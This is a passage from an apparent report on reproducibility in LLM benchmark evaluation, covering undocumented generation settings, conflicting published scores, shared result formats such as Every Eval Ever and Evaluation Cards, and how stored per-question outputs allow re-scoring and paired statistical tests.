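A reader can make these checks only if the papers state their settings. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine configuration fields in the documentation of eight cybersecurity benchmarks. Of the 72 fields, 36 were undefined. For another eight, the documentation conflicted with the released files or the files conflicted with each other. That left 28 fields that a reader could reproduce from the documentation, which didn't give the stop sequences for any of the benchmarks.

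MMLU-CS has one gap in its documented evaluation settings, while RedSage-Bench and SecBench have eight each. RedSage-Bench has two example scripts that differ in temperature, chat formatting and output length limit. SECURE's paper specifies a temperature of 0.7, but its release has no code for running the models. AthenaBench's severity score depends on a constant, 7.7, that appears only in a configuration file and not in the paper. Released code fills some of these gaps, but an evaluator who works from a paper alone has to guess the missing settings.

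Published results are documented even less well than the benchmarks. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric from public sources. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one of the few fields needed to repeat the test. The limit on output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%.

Both the developer and an outside party had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the developers' entries had 0.0% of the basic fields filled in, and the outside parties' entries had 16.6%.

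These percentages describe what the database contains, so they may overstate how much the original sources omit. A developer may have reported the temperature in an appendix that nobody copied into the database. Temperature also doesn't affect likelihood scoring, so readers don't need it for those results. Even so, details left in appendices are unlikely to be the only reason for an average of 0.0%.

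Reuel and colleagues also found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. The threshold does not account for sampling error, so some of these differences may be noise.

There is little evidence about individual laboratories' reports from 2026. Türkoğlu's sample includes only two reports from that year, and the counts of re-run and copied scores combine all years. The sample also leaves out closed models and open models that do not link to a paper, which are probably less well documented.

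Papers on agents seem to disclose less than papers on ordinary benchmarks. Moghadasi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored papers from 0 to 1 on their disclosure in five fields. Eight agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, while four older benchmarks averaged 0.66. The largest gaps were in cost and the description of the harness, and of the two, only the harness description affects whether scores are comparable.

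### Shared records of results

The simplest way to report evaluation settings is to name the LM Evaluation Harness task, its version, and the version of the library. Biderman and colleagues say this has become a de facto standard among the harness's users. An evaluator who changes the prompt or the metric can share the changed configuration file, so others don't have to work out the settings from a written description. But the task name doesn't identify the inference engine or the company that served the model, and both can change a score.

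Every Eval Ever, the format that Batzner and colleagues propose, covers results from any framework. Each record is a structured file that contains:

- who ran the evaluation, and whether they developed the model
- the model, and the service or engine that ran it
- generation settings such as temperature and stop sequences
- the metric, its range, and whether higher or lower is better
- optionally, a linked file with the prompt, output and score for each question

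Programs convert logs from HELM, Inspect and the LM Evaluation Harness into this format. By May 2026, the public collection held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. Berriche and colleagues publish their scores there, and Reuel and colleagues use it as a source for their database.

The format accepts incomplete records because a strict one would exclude most existing results, so many fields are empty. On average across the 31 source formats, only 23% of records include the temperature and only 23% include the generation cap. The collection also keeps contradictory results, such as both of LLaMA-65B's well-known MMLU scores, along with the settings that explain them.

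Evaluation Cards, the system by Reuel and colleagues, adds warnings to such records when settings are missing or sources conflict, and shows whether the developer or an outsider reported a score. Its basic reproducibility test checks only for the temperature and the generation cap, plus three more fields for agents. A record could pass without stating its extraction rule, so passing doesn't ensure that the score can be compared with others.

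Li and colleagues propose the GRID card, a disclosure template for researchers. The three frameworks they compared still gave different results when the easily reported settings matched, so a useful card must also state the exact prompt and which text or probability the program scored.

### What stored outputs allow

If a paper publishes the model's raw outputs, readers can do several of the checks themselves. In the invented example, a reader with Alder's replies could re-score them under the last-number rule and count the truncated ones. Readers can also still use the stored outputs after a company withdraws the model from its API.

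Answers to individual questions also allow a more precise statistical comparison. Birch's lead of 2.5 points over Alder is 33 questions. If Birch alone is right on 50 questions and Alder alone on 17, the standard error of the difference is about √(50 + 17), or 8.2 questions, so the lead is four standard errors. If the counts are 122 and 89, the lead is still 33 questions but only 2.3 standard errors. The average scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the answers to individual questions. This test accounts only for sampling error, so it is useful mainly when both models ran under the same settings.

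Comparing individual outputs can also reveal faults that averages hide. Batzner and colleagues re-ran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the results with the official records question by question. On one benchmark, the two runs used different questions despite following the same recipe, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official replies from the Pythia models were empty and scored zero, while the new replies contained text and scored slightly above zero. Batzner and colleagues note that they can't always identify the cause of a difference when details about how the model was run are missing.
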